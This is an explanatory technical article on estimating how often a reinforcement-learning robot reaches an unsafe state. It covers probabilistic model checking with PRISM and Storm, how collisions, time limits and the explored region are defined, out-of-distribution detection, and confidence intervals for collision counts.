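# Estimating how often a reinforcement-learning robot reaches an unsafe state, with probabilistic model checking

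## What is being estimated, and what probabilistic model checking does

Reinforcement learning trains a robot controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a numerical reward scores what happened, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. This procedure does not guarantee that the finished robot will avoid collisions or stay in situations like those it trained on. Anyone who has to approve the robot therefore wants to know the probability that a run starting in a realistic situation will reach an unsafe state.

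Probabilistic model checking is a family of techniques for computing such probabilities from a mathematical model of a system. The earliest work dates from the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) says its main purpose was to establish that randomized algorithms were correct. Engineers have since applied the techniques to airbags, pacemakers, spacecraft and mobile robots.

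### Policies, episodes and rewards

A policy is the robot's trained controller, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to an action. On a small wheeled robot, the input might be laser distance readings and the output a forward speed and a turning speed. Training changes the network's parameters, so a safety estimate applies only to one fixed set of parameters, called a policy version.

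The policy version also includes how the robot picks its action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random from probabilities the network outputs. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a stochastic policy for Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of eventually colliding was 1.0 when the policy drew its actions at random, and 0.0 when the same network always took its most probable action. A probability measured in one mode therefore doesn't apply to a robot shipped in the other.

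An episode is one run of the robot from a start state until it reaches the goal, meets an unsafe outcome or runs out of time. It consists of steps, and in each step the robot senses, acts and receives a reward. Training aims at a high expected sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

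A high average reward does not show how often the robot collides, because the reward combines collisions with everything else the designer cares about. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision and loses one point per step. A policy that always reaches the goal in 30 steps without colliding averages 70 points, and so does a policy whose episodes last 20 steps and end in a collision 5% of the time and at the goal otherwise.

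In Gross and Spieker's Avoidance environment, a grid with one agent and two moving obstacles, every step without a collision earns 100 points and a collision ends the episode. The trained policy averaged 6,194 points, or about 62 collision-free steps per episode. Its probability of colliding within 100 steps was 0.84. Someone who knew the average score but not the reward rule could not have guessed this probability.

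A robot can also earn low reward while having few collisions. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, followed a simulated robot through its first 300 training episodes. Early on, the high penalty for crashing made the policy cautious, so safety was high but the robot hardly ever completed its mission.

Gross and Spieker argue that rewards are generally not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements. That seems too strong for a plain collision, because a separate score of 1 for episodes with a collision and 0 for all others would average to the collision probability. But training rewards also contain other terms, and the average reward does not separate them.

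### From a decision process to a Markov chain

Computing a collision probability instead of observing it requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move from one situation to the next, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function, and labels that mark the states that matter, such as "collision" or "goal". For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, the transition function gives the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption is called the Markov property.

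An MDP leaves open which action the robot takes. A discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC, has no such choice left in it: each state has one set of probabilities for the next state, and they add up to 1. Fixing the policy turns an MDP into a DTMC. If the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a\mid s)\, T(s,a,s').$$

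Gross and Spieker calculate one such entry as an example. The action "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, and the policy chooses "up" in A with probability 0.3. The policy's only other action in A does not lead to B, so the chain goes from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For a deterministic policy, the sum has a single term.

The construction requires a memoryless policy, one that chooses actions based only on the current state. Some robots use recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier observations. Treating the network's memory as part of the state still produces a chain, but it increases the number of states, often beyond what a computer can handle.

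When no policy is fixed, a model checker returns the lowest or highest probability that any policy for the MDP could produce. Gross and Spieker ran their collision query on the whole Avoidance environment without the trained policy and got 1.0, compared with 0.84 for the trained policy. The 1.0 depends only on the environment and the choices it allows, not on the policy they trained.

### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

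Reachability is the event that a run enters some given set of states. Here the set, call it $B$, contains the unsafe ones. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability that the chain, starting in state $s$, enters $B$ within $k$ steps. If $s$ is already in $B$, then $x_k(s) = 1$ for every $k$. For any other state,

$$x_0(s) = 0, \qquad x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

To reach an unsafe state within $k$ steps, the robot takes one step to some state $s'$ and then must reach an unsafe state from $s'$ within the remaining $k-1$ steps. The calculation starts at $k=0$ and repeats the sum for every state at each successive $k$, up to the required number of steps. States that end an episode, such as the goal, get a transition to themselves with probability 1, so the run stays there.

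As $k$ grows, $x_k(s)$ rises toward $x(s)$, the probability of ever reaching $B$. These probabilities satisfy a system of linear equations, which Kwiatkowska and Parker give for the general case in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*. In it, $x(s)$ is 1 for states that are certain to reach $B$, 0 for states that cannot reach it, and $\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x(s')$ for the rest. The checker has to find the zeros beforehand by looking at which states connect to which, because otherwise the equation for the goal state would be $x = x$, which any number solves.

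Real episodes do not all begin in the same state. If $\mu(s)$ is the start distribution, the overall figure for the robot is the weighted average $\sum_s \mu(s)\,x_k(s)$. A tool may not compute this average by default. PRISM, one of the two main model checkers, reports the range of values across the initial states when a model has several. A simple way to get the average is to add an artificial initial state that branches to the real ones with the probabilities in $\mu$, and to allow one extra step for it.

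Model checkers take their questions in a formal language. For Markov chains the common one is probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Three queries cover most of what a safety assessor asks about a robot. In PRISM's notation they are:

| Query | In words |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "collision" ]` | What is the probability that the robot ever collides? |
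| `P=? [ F<=k "collision" ]` | What is the probability that it collides within k steps? |
| `P=? [ !"goal" U "collision" ]` | What is the probability that it collides before it has reached the goal? |

`F` stands for "eventually" (or "future"), `!` for "not" and `U` for "until". The formula with `U` means that the robot stays out of goal states until it collides. If the model stops at the goal, the queries for ever colliding and for colliding before the goal have the same answer. The answers differ if the robot carries on to its next task in the model.

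The unbounded query is nearly useless for a robot that runs indefinitely. If a collision remains possible from every state the robot can reach, then in a finite chain it will eventually happen with probability 1, however small the chance per step. The bounded query avoids this problem, provided the user converts $k$ into time. At ten actions per second, 600 steps take one minute.

A PCTL formula compares a probability with a limit and is either true or false, as in `P<0.01 [ F<=600 "collision" ]`. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that asking for the probability itself goes beyond the formal logic, although the tools allow it. The probability is usually more useful than a true-or-false answer. Dong and colleagues point out that it shows how far the result is from the required limit and gives a benchmark for later updates.

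### Numerical and statistical model checking

PRISM takes a model written in its own modeling language and a list of properties to check. Storm, the other widely used tool, also reads the PRISM language, as well as models in the JANI interchange format, models given as explicit tables of states and transitions, and models built in Python. Both tools can check whether a value meets a limit, returning true or false, or compute the value itself. For an MDP, they can also produce a policy that attains the best value. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists another outcome, familiar to users of large models, in which the checker runs out of computational resources before it has an answer.

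Numerical model checking computes the probability from all the model's transition probabilities, using the recursion or the linear equations above. Most of the methods are iterative, and by default PRISM stops when the relative difference between two successive iterations is less than 10⁻⁶. The result can still be further than that from the true value, because the iteration may be converging slowly. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* describes PRISM's interval iteration, which gives a firmer guarantee by approaching the answer from both below and above.

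The precision setting can affect the result. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game, Orchard, as their running example and compute a winning probability of 0.63 under the best strategy. When they loosen Storm's precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the result drops to 0.58. If the hope is for a collision probability below one in a thousand, a loose absolute tolerance could be larger than the probability itself.

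Statistical model checking estimates the same probability from sampled runs. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the approach as simulating finitely many runs of the system and testing whether the sample supports the specification. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) treats each run as a yes-or-no trial of whether the property holds, and derives the number of runs from the error and confidence that the user chooses. The result is an estimate with a confidence interval.

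PRISM can do both. Storm did not support the statistical kind when its developers launched it, as they acknowledged in *A STORM is Coming* (2017). The attraction of sampling is that the tool never has to build the full set of states, so it still works on models too large for the numerical method. It has its own limits, and PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* sets out two that bear on robots:

- A query without a step limit may stay undecided on a sampled run. PRISM cuts runs off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if some of them have not settled the question.
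- On an MDP, PRISM resolves the open choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. Someone who forgets to put the policy into the model therefore gets the collision rate of a robot that picks its actions blindly.

The runs can come from the robot, its simulator, or a Markov model that the tool samples. A million runs sampled from a Markov chain let us estimate that chain's behavior very precisely, but if the chain was built from forty episodes, those episodes are still the only evidence about the robot.

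### Where the figure can come from

The most direct way to estimate how often the robot reaches an unsafe state is to run one policy version for a number of episodes and divide the number of unsafe episodes by the total. This is in effect statistical model checking, with the robot or a simulator supplying the runs. It requires neither a list of states nor the Markov property. The result depends on the policy version, the start distribution, the time limit and where the episodes ran, so a collision rate measured in a simulator applies only to that simulator. The number of episodes also limits the precision of the estimate.

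Robots like theirs usually have no formal model of the environment, so Dong and colleagues fitted a Markov chain to the episodes. They grouped the moments of each sampled run into bands by distance to the nearest obstacle, estimated from counts how often the robot moved from one band to another, and entered the resulting chain into PRISM. Such a chain can combine parts of different episodes into paths that no single episode followed. The computed probability depends on everything that a direct count of unsafe episodes depends on, and also on the grouping of states, called an abstraction in model checking. A robot 1.5 meters from a wall and driving toward it is in the same band as one at the same distance driving away, though their risks differ. If the bands hide such a difference, the computed probability can be wrong even with plenty of data.

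If a model of the environment already exists, the estimate can come from that model and the policy network, without test episodes. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, starts in the initial state, queries the policy in every state it can reach, and adds only the next states that the chosen action makes possible. Other methods analyze the network's arithmetic over ranges of inputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a mixed approach called deep statistical model checking, in which the network chooses the actions while the checker samples runs from the given model.

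Numerical checking computes a figure from a given model without sampling error. The figure still depends on the model being right and on the policy and environment fitting the model's form. For Gross and Spieker's method, this means a memoryless policy and discrete states and actions. Small changes in a model's probabilities can change the result substantially. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die in the game Orchard vary by up to 1/36 from the fair 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. A robot model needs similar probabilities, such as the chance that a wheel slips or that a sensor misses an obstacle, and someone has to measure or guess them.

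## Defining the unsafe outcomes and the episodes to run

A robot's measured collision rate depends on choices the engineer makes before the first episode. Suppose an engineer tests one policy version of a small wheeled robot crossing a cluttered room. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps, at ten steps per second. Of 100 episodes, 90 end at the goal and 6 in a collision. The engineer stops the other 4 when the robot leaves the explored region, the part of the state space that training or earlier tests covered densely enough. Dividing collisions by all episodes gives 6%, but other choices could have given 3% or 41% for the same robot.

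### What counts as a collision

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from an accident, in which harm occurs. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, note that a wrong decision by the controller does not always cause harm. If the unsafe outcome is defined only as "contact", it includes both a brush against a curtain and a blow to someone's shin. A usable definition therefore names the objects that matter, the speed or force at which contact counts, and the signal that detects it.

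Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured how much a simulator's handling of contact affects results. They ran six published navigation agents, which follow written instructions through simulated buildings, under two simulator settings. An agent that drives into a wall moves along it under "sliding" and stays where it is under "blocking". Under sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes contained at least one contact. Switching to blocking lowered the success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. If 38.5% of the wheeled robot's 90 successes included an uncounted contact, about 35 more collisions would raise the figure from 6% to 41%.

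The detection signal can also miss contacts. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot receives a command to drive forward and moves less than a tenth of a millimeter. A robot sliding along a wall moves farther than that, so the software records nothing. Estimating the probability of a collision per episode also requires counting episodes with a collision rather than collision steps. A robot that pushes against a chair leg for 30 steps produces 30 collision steps but only one episode with a collision.

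Task failure is a poor measure of safety, so unsafe outcomes need a separate count. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes each in the training environment and five altered ones. They counted any fall of the box from more than 10 centimeters onto the floor or table as critical.

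| Environment | Target reached | Target missed | Episodes with a critical fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 86 | 52 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 18 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 11 | 12 |
| Box moves by itself | 44 | 56 | 68 |

With the heavy box, the arm missed the target in 18 episodes and the box fell in 30, so at least 12 of the episodes with a fall must have counted as successes.

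### Time limits and time-outs

A longer time limit gives the robot more opportunity to collide. If the risk per step is constant and a 200-step episode has a 6% chance of collision, the chance is 3.0% for 100 steps and 11.6% for 400. The limit should match the length of the real task.

A short time limit also favors slow robots. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) reports that, on hardware, a safety filter prevented collisions around unfamiliar obstacles but raised the mean time to the goal. With a short limit, more of the slower robot's episodes would end before it reached the difficult part of the route, which would account for some of its apparent safety.

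An evaluation needs a rule for scoring episodes that time out. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) end an episode at the goal, at a collision or after 200 steps, and count only reaching the goal as a success. Their baseline policy succeeded in 93% of tasks in its training environment. The other 7% ended in a collision or a time-out, so 7% is only an upper limit on the collision rate in those tests.

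Suppose 10 of the wheeled robot's 90 successful episodes had timed out without a collision instead. If the question is whether the robot collides within 200 steps, these episodes count as "no" and the estimate stays at 6%. Scoring them as unsafe would wrongly raise it to 16%, and deleting them would wrongly raise it to 6 out of 90, or 6.7%. If the question is whether the robot collides before reaching the goal, however long that takes, the ten episodes are unresolved and the engineer should report them separately.

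### Where the episodes start

The start distribution can change the result as much as the policy does. When Haider and colleagues placed the box near the table's edge and changed nothing else, critical falls rose from 0 to 12 in 100 episodes. If one in ten real tasks began that way, the overall rate would be about 1.2%. The surroundings also matter. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' baseline dropped from 93% to 74% in an environment it had not trained in.

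Deliberately difficult tests are good for finding failures. The humanoid researchers hung thin cardboard tubes at head height because the robot's laser scanner barely registers them. But a collision rate from such a layout is not a rate for ordinary use. To get one, the engineer can sort the starts into groups and weight each group by its share of real tasks:

$$\hat p = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{c_g}{n_g},$$

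where $w_g$ is the share of real tasks in group $g$, $n_g$ the number of test episodes and $c_g$ the number of collisions. Suppose half of the wheeled robot's 100 episodes began in tight spots and produced five of the six collisions. If only 10% of real tasks begin in tight spots, the weighted figure is 0.9 × 1/50 + 0.1 × 5/50, or 2.8%. Without reliable weights, it is better to report the two rates separately.

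### Freezing the policy, switching off noise and resetting

Training has to stop before the test begins. If the policy kept learning during the 100 episodes and its collision probability fell steadily from 10% to 2%, the expected number of collisions would be 6, three times the number expected from the final policy. If the probability rose steadily from 2% to 10%, the expected number would also be 6, and the final policy would look safer than it is.

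Even when a policy is properly frozen for testing, its results provide little evidence about the training method in general. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained and froze ten policies per environment. They treated each policy as one observation because episodes from the same policy share its behavior.

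Many training algorithms add random actions so that the robot tries new things. Mittag and colleagues left this exploration noise on in their evaluation, and policies that choose from a fixed list of actions took a random one 5% of the time. At that rate, a 200-step episode contains ten random actions on average, and fewer than one episode in 25,000 contains none. Leaving the noise on is reasonable for comparing detectors, but collisions should be counted with it off if the robot will ship without it. The noise usually adds collisions near obstacles, although it can also free a robot that would otherwise stay stuck until the time limit.

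The engineer also has to disable other training settings before evaluation. Wang and colleagues let the robot continue after a collision during training, so that it learns more from difficult spots, and turn this off for evaluation. If an engineer left it on and logged only how each episode ended, some of the six episodes with collisions would be recorded as reaching the goal.

Each episode also needs a new starting state, drawn independently of how the last episode ended. If the engineer restarted the robot where it had crashed, it might hit the same obstacle several times in a row at nearly the same heading. A single corner might then account for three of the six collisions instead of one, and proper resets would have given an estimate of about 4%. In a simulator, running a deterministic policy with the same random seed repeats one episode a hundred times, so the estimate is either 0% or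 100%.

### Defining the explored region

The strictest definition that Haider and colleagues consider treats everything the robot did not directly encounter in training as unknown. Continuous sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so under this definition nearly every episode would leave the explored region at its first step. A practical criterion has to count a state as known if it is similar enough to those encountered in training.

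The easiest method to explain is a grid, in which the engineer divides each dimension of the state into intervals and calls a cell explored if the robot visited it at least, say, 20 times. Three dimensions with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells. The robot arm's observation has 25 dimensions, which would give 10²⁵ cells, nearly all of them unvisited. Larger cells reduce the number but group unvisited states with visited ones.

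The safety estimate also depends on what the method assumes about empty cells. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) group visited states into boxes. They initially assume the whole state space is safe and split a box when the robot finds an unsafe state inside it. This works for their purpose of steering further training away from known dangers, but in a safety estimate the same assumption would give unvisited space a risk of zero.

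An engineer can avoid the grid by measuring the distance to the nearest training state. A state counts as explored if that distance is below a chosen threshold. Using the tenth-nearest training state instead prevents one stray visit from marking a whole area as explored. The result depends on how the engineer scales meters against radians, and on whether the state includes whatever has changed. Haider and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector raised an alarm in time for 92% of critical falls when the box started near the edge, but for 10% when the box was heavier. The arm's observation contained positions and movements but no weight, so the heavy box looked normal until the arm tried to lift it.

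A density model fits a probability distribution to the training states, and a state counts as explored if its density is high enough. The simplest version fits one mean and covariance, which in effect draws an ellipsoid around the data. If the robot trained in two rooms, the ellipsoid also covers the unvisited corridor between them. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each training state, so it can fit separate clusters like these. However, it gets worse as the number of dimensions grows and is sensitive to the width of the bumps, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026).

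Their later comparison of detectors illustrates both problems. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Kernel density scored 0.82 on a lunar lander with 8 state dimensions and 0.65 on a four-legged robot with 27. The ellipsoid method scored 0.96 on a humanoid and 0.65 on a swinging two-link arm. An engineer can't assume that a criterion that worked on one robot will work on another.

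The last common option is to train several networks on different samples of the same data, usually to predict the next state, and to count a state as explored if their predictions agree. The predictions can agree and still be wrong, especially if the networks share an architecture and the same gaps in their data. The disagreement score isn't a probability either, so there is no natural threshold for it. This method averaged 0.86 in the same comparison.

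Detectors that compare the predicted next state with the actual one did better, up to 0.96. They are useful alongside a measure of coverage, but they are a poor replacement for it. If a robot turns into a corridor it has never seen, but the floor and wheels are the same as usual, it moves exactly as predicted and the detector doesn't trigger.

The engineer needs to set the threshold carefully, whichever criterion they pick. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, most detectors are set to flag about 5% of time steps in normal operation, so a normal 200-step episode contains ten alarms on average. Alarms come in clusters, so some episodes would have none, but a rule that stops the episode at the first alarm could still end most normal runs. The engineer can avoid this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each normal episode. However, if 5% of normal episodes may exceed that threshold,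 about 5 in 100 will exit because of false alarms, and the wheeled robot's 4 exits would be no more than expected from false alarms alone.

The region should be defined using data from earlier episodes, because the test episodes would never leave a region drawn around them. The region should also stay fixed during the test, although retraining will change it later.

### Whether detection makes the robot safer

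The same detectors can run while the robot is in use and switch it to a fallback, such as stopping. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this use as the reason reliable detection matters. The evidence so far is less encouraging than the AUROC scores suggest.

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on the robot arm, and all averaged an AUROC of about 0.90 at telling altered environments from the original. To find out whether detection would have prevented accidents, they replayed each episode with a critical fall and looked for the last moment when freezing the arm would still have prevented it. On average, that moment came 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the alteration. The detectors raised the alarm in time for 52% to 65% of critical events, with false-positive rates of 81% to 85%. With the moving box, freezing the arm could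 have prevented the fall in only 27 of the 68 critical episodes, however early the alarm came.

A better fallback helps, but it takes over often. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for an electricity network that hands over to a conventional optimizer when its uncertainty estimate is high. The fallback removed 94.0% of the gap in constraint cost in critical states, but it took over in 75.8% of the test episodes, so much of the improvement came from using the learned controller less. With a looser threshold, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the gap.

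A poor recovery controller can be less safe than none. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller that caught 97% of impending falls in a screening test reduced a simulated walker's falls during training by a factor of 3.94. Controllers that caught 72% and 58% led to roughly three times as many falls as having no controller.

Ordinary collisions may be easier to predict by looking for obstacles directly than by looking for unfamiliar situations. Pham and colleagues found that depth measurements and the robot's recent movements predicted contact better than the policy's own confidence scores. A guard based on depth and recent movements cut collision steps by 62% to 98% under blocking.

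If the detector and fallback will ship with the policy, these results seem to us to support testing all three together. In that case, the engineer should freeze the detector, its threshold and the fallback along with the policy version.

### Why an exit is not yet a collision

Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision. Their robot arm had never trained with a heavy box, yet 70 of 100 episodes had no critical fall. Across the five altered environments, the share of episodes with a critical fall ranged from 12% to 68%. After an exit, the earlier data cannot be used to predict what happens next.

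Let $C$ be the event that the robot would collide within the time limit if nobody intervened, and $E$ the event that it leaves the explored region before colliding. If $q$ is the probability of a later collision given such an exit, then

$$P(C) = P(C \text{ before exit}) + q\,P(E).$$

When episodes stop at the exit, the test provides no information about $q$. It must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$P(C \text{ before exit}) \;\le\; P(C) \;\le\; P(C \text{ before exit}) + P(E).$$

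For the wheeled robot, 6 collisions and 4 exits in 100 episodes put the observed collision frequency between 6% and 10%, depending on how many of the four stopped episodes would have ended in a collision. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling only 100 episodes, so the estimate also needs a confidence interval.

Deleting the four exits would give 6 out of 96, or 6.25%, but this assumes that the robot is as safe in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. Using the robot arm's range of 12% to 68% would narrow the bracket to 6.5% to 8.7%, but nothing justifies applying an arm's results to a wheeled robot. Where a model of the environment exists, verifying the unexplored states can sometimes give a better limit on $q$.

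In a Markov chain with states labeled "exit", two queries return the ends of the bracket:

- `P=? [ !"exit" U<=200 "collision" ]` for the lower end
- `P=? [ F<=200 ("collision" | "exit") ]` for the upper end

A stricter criterion for the explored region widens the range between the lower and upper figures. The robot would leave the region more often, so some of the six collisions might come after an exit and no longer count toward the lower figure. Exits in episodes that currently reach the goal would raise the upper figure. A looser criterion narrows the range by treating places with less data as explored.

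In a simulator, the engineer can avoid the problem by letting each episode continue after the exit and recording both the exit and the final outcome. The engineer can then count how often collisions occur. On a physical robot, continuing may be too dangerous, which is why the test stops at the exit.

### From risk per step to risk per episode and per year

Let $h_t$ be the probability of a collision at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of a collision within $k$ steps is

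$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-h)^k \text{ if the risk is constant.}$$

If every episode lasted 200 steps, a 6% risk per episode would correspond to a constant risk of about 0.00031 per step. When each try causes damage with a fixed probability $\mu$, the first damage comes after $1/\mu$ tries on average, a fact that Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) use in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. At this per-step risk, the average is about 3,200 steps, or a little over five minutes of driving.

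A per-step risk is hard to interpret without the length of a step. If the same robot drove the same way but chose actions twenty times a second instead of ten, its risk per step would halve while its risk per minute stayed the same. Risk also varies along the route, so an average from a test with long stretches of open floor will be too low for a building full of doorways, even if the episodes have the same number of steps.

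The conversion to a year works the same way, with episodes in place of steps. A robot that does 20 tasks a day completes 7,300 a year. At a 6% risk of collision per episode, it would have 438 collisions a year on average, and at 10% it would have 730. To keep the chance of any collision in a year to 10%, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 69,000, which is far too low to demonstrate with 100 episodes.

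The expected number of collisions is the number of episodes times the average risk, whether or not the episodes are independent. The chance of at least one collision in $n$ episodes with risk $p$ each is $1-(1-p)^n$ only when the episodes are independent. If collisions cluster, for instance because of a newly installed glass door that the laser scanner can't detect, a robot can have more collision-free years than the formula predicts and still average the same number of collisions.

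## Estimating a probability from episode counts, and how many episodes it takes

The wheeled robot collided in 6 of its 100 test episodes, which suggests a collision probability of 6%. A robot with a true probability of 3% or 11% could have produced the same count. The engineer can use the binomial distribution to work out which probabilities fit the count and how many more episodes would narrow them down.

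### Episodes as independent trials

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains a collision. Suppose $p$ is the same for every episode and no episode affects another. The number of collisions $K$ in $n$ episodes then follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The value of $p$ that makes the observed count most probable is $\hat p = k/n$. If the engineer repeated the whole test many times, $\hat p$ would scatter around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 episodes and a true risk of 6%, the standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points, and running four times as many episodes would halve it.

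Random starts do not violate these assumptions, even though some starts are riskier than others, because drawing the start is part of the trial and $p$ is the average risk over the start distribution. Shared conditions are a bigger problem because they can make outcomes dependent. Suppose the 100 episodes took place in ten rooms, ten in each, and the robot will work in many other rooms. If outcomes in the same room have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times the binomial value. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 53 independent episodes, and an interval computed with $n=100$ is too narrow.

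A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. The actual percentage is the procedure's coverage. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, call a procedure sound if its coverage reaches the stated level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, require this for every possible $p$. Many textbook methods reach that level only on average over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. That average is of little use for testing a robot, because acceptable collision probabilities are all close to 0, where these methods often do badly.

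### Computing the interval

The simplest method replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. It gives the Wald interval,

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 6 collisions in 100 episodes, it runs from 1.3% to 10.7%. For 0 collisions in 20 episodes, the square root is zero and so is the width of the interval. After less than seven minutes of driving, the engineer would be claiming with 95% confidence that the robot never collides.

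Longer tests have the same problem if collisions are rare. At a true risk of 1%, 37% of 100-episode tests contain no collision and produce an interval of zero width, so coverage is about 63% instead of 95%. Budde and colleagues found the same problem with a normal interval for an average reward that depended on a rare, large reward. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. If the large reward occurs once in 1,000 runs, 61% of 500-run tests don't contain it.

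The Wilson interval also uses the normal curve, but with the spread that each candidate value of $p$ would produce. It keeps every $p$ for which $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

After 0 collisions in 20 episodes, the interval extends to 16.1%, which is far more sensible, but its coverage can still fall short. If the true risk is 0.88%, a single collision in 20 episodes gives an interval that starts at 0.89%, just above the true risk. Only tests without a collision give an interval that contains the true risk, and they make up 84% of all tests.

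A continuity correction widens the Wilson interval slightly. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists the corrected interval among the methods with guaranteed coverage. Budde and colleagues, including all three of those researchers, later classed it as unsound because its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Both conditions hold when an engineer wants a high-confidence statement about rare collisions.

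The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Let $\delta$ be the permitted error probability, here 0.05. The upper end is the value of $p$ at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only $\delta/2$, and the lower end is the value at which a count as high as the observed one would:

$$P(K\le k\mid p_{\text{up}})=\delta/2,\qquad P(K\ge k\mid p_{\text{low}})=\delta/2.$$

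With no collisions, the lower end of the interval is 0. At a true risk of 2.2%, the wheeled robot would have a 2.5% chance of six or more collisions, and at 12.6% it would have a 2.5% chance of six or fewer, so its interval runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. Software computes the ends as quantiles of Beta distributions, $B(\delta/2;\,k,\,n-k+1)$ and $B(1-\delta/2;\,k+1,\,n-k)$.

A Bayesian analysis also uses a Beta distribution, but it starts with a prior, a probability distribution for $p$ before the test, and updates it with the counts. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, the posterior after the test is $\text{Beta}(a+k,\,b+n-k)$. With a uniform prior ($a=b=1$), the wheeled robot's posterior is $\text{Beta}(7,95)$, which has a mean of 6.9%. The engineer can then say that $p$ is below 10% with a probability of 89%. A confidence interval doesn't support that kind of statement.

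The drawback of a Bayesian interval is that it depends on the choice of prior. After 0 collisions in 20 episodes, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 13.3%, while Jeffreys' prior, with $a=b=0.5$, gives about 9%. Both are standard choices when nothing is known in advance. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they can't justify any prior for a general Markov system, although they accept them where a prior is known. A later section covers priors based on earlier tests.

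| Method, at 95% | 0 collisions in 20 | 6 collisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (normal approximation) | 0% to 0% | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 2.8% to 12.5% |

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, and there is little reason to use anything else for collision counts. Its coverage is often higher than stated, so the interval is a bit wider than necessary. In the table, the excess is at most 0.7 percentage points at either end.

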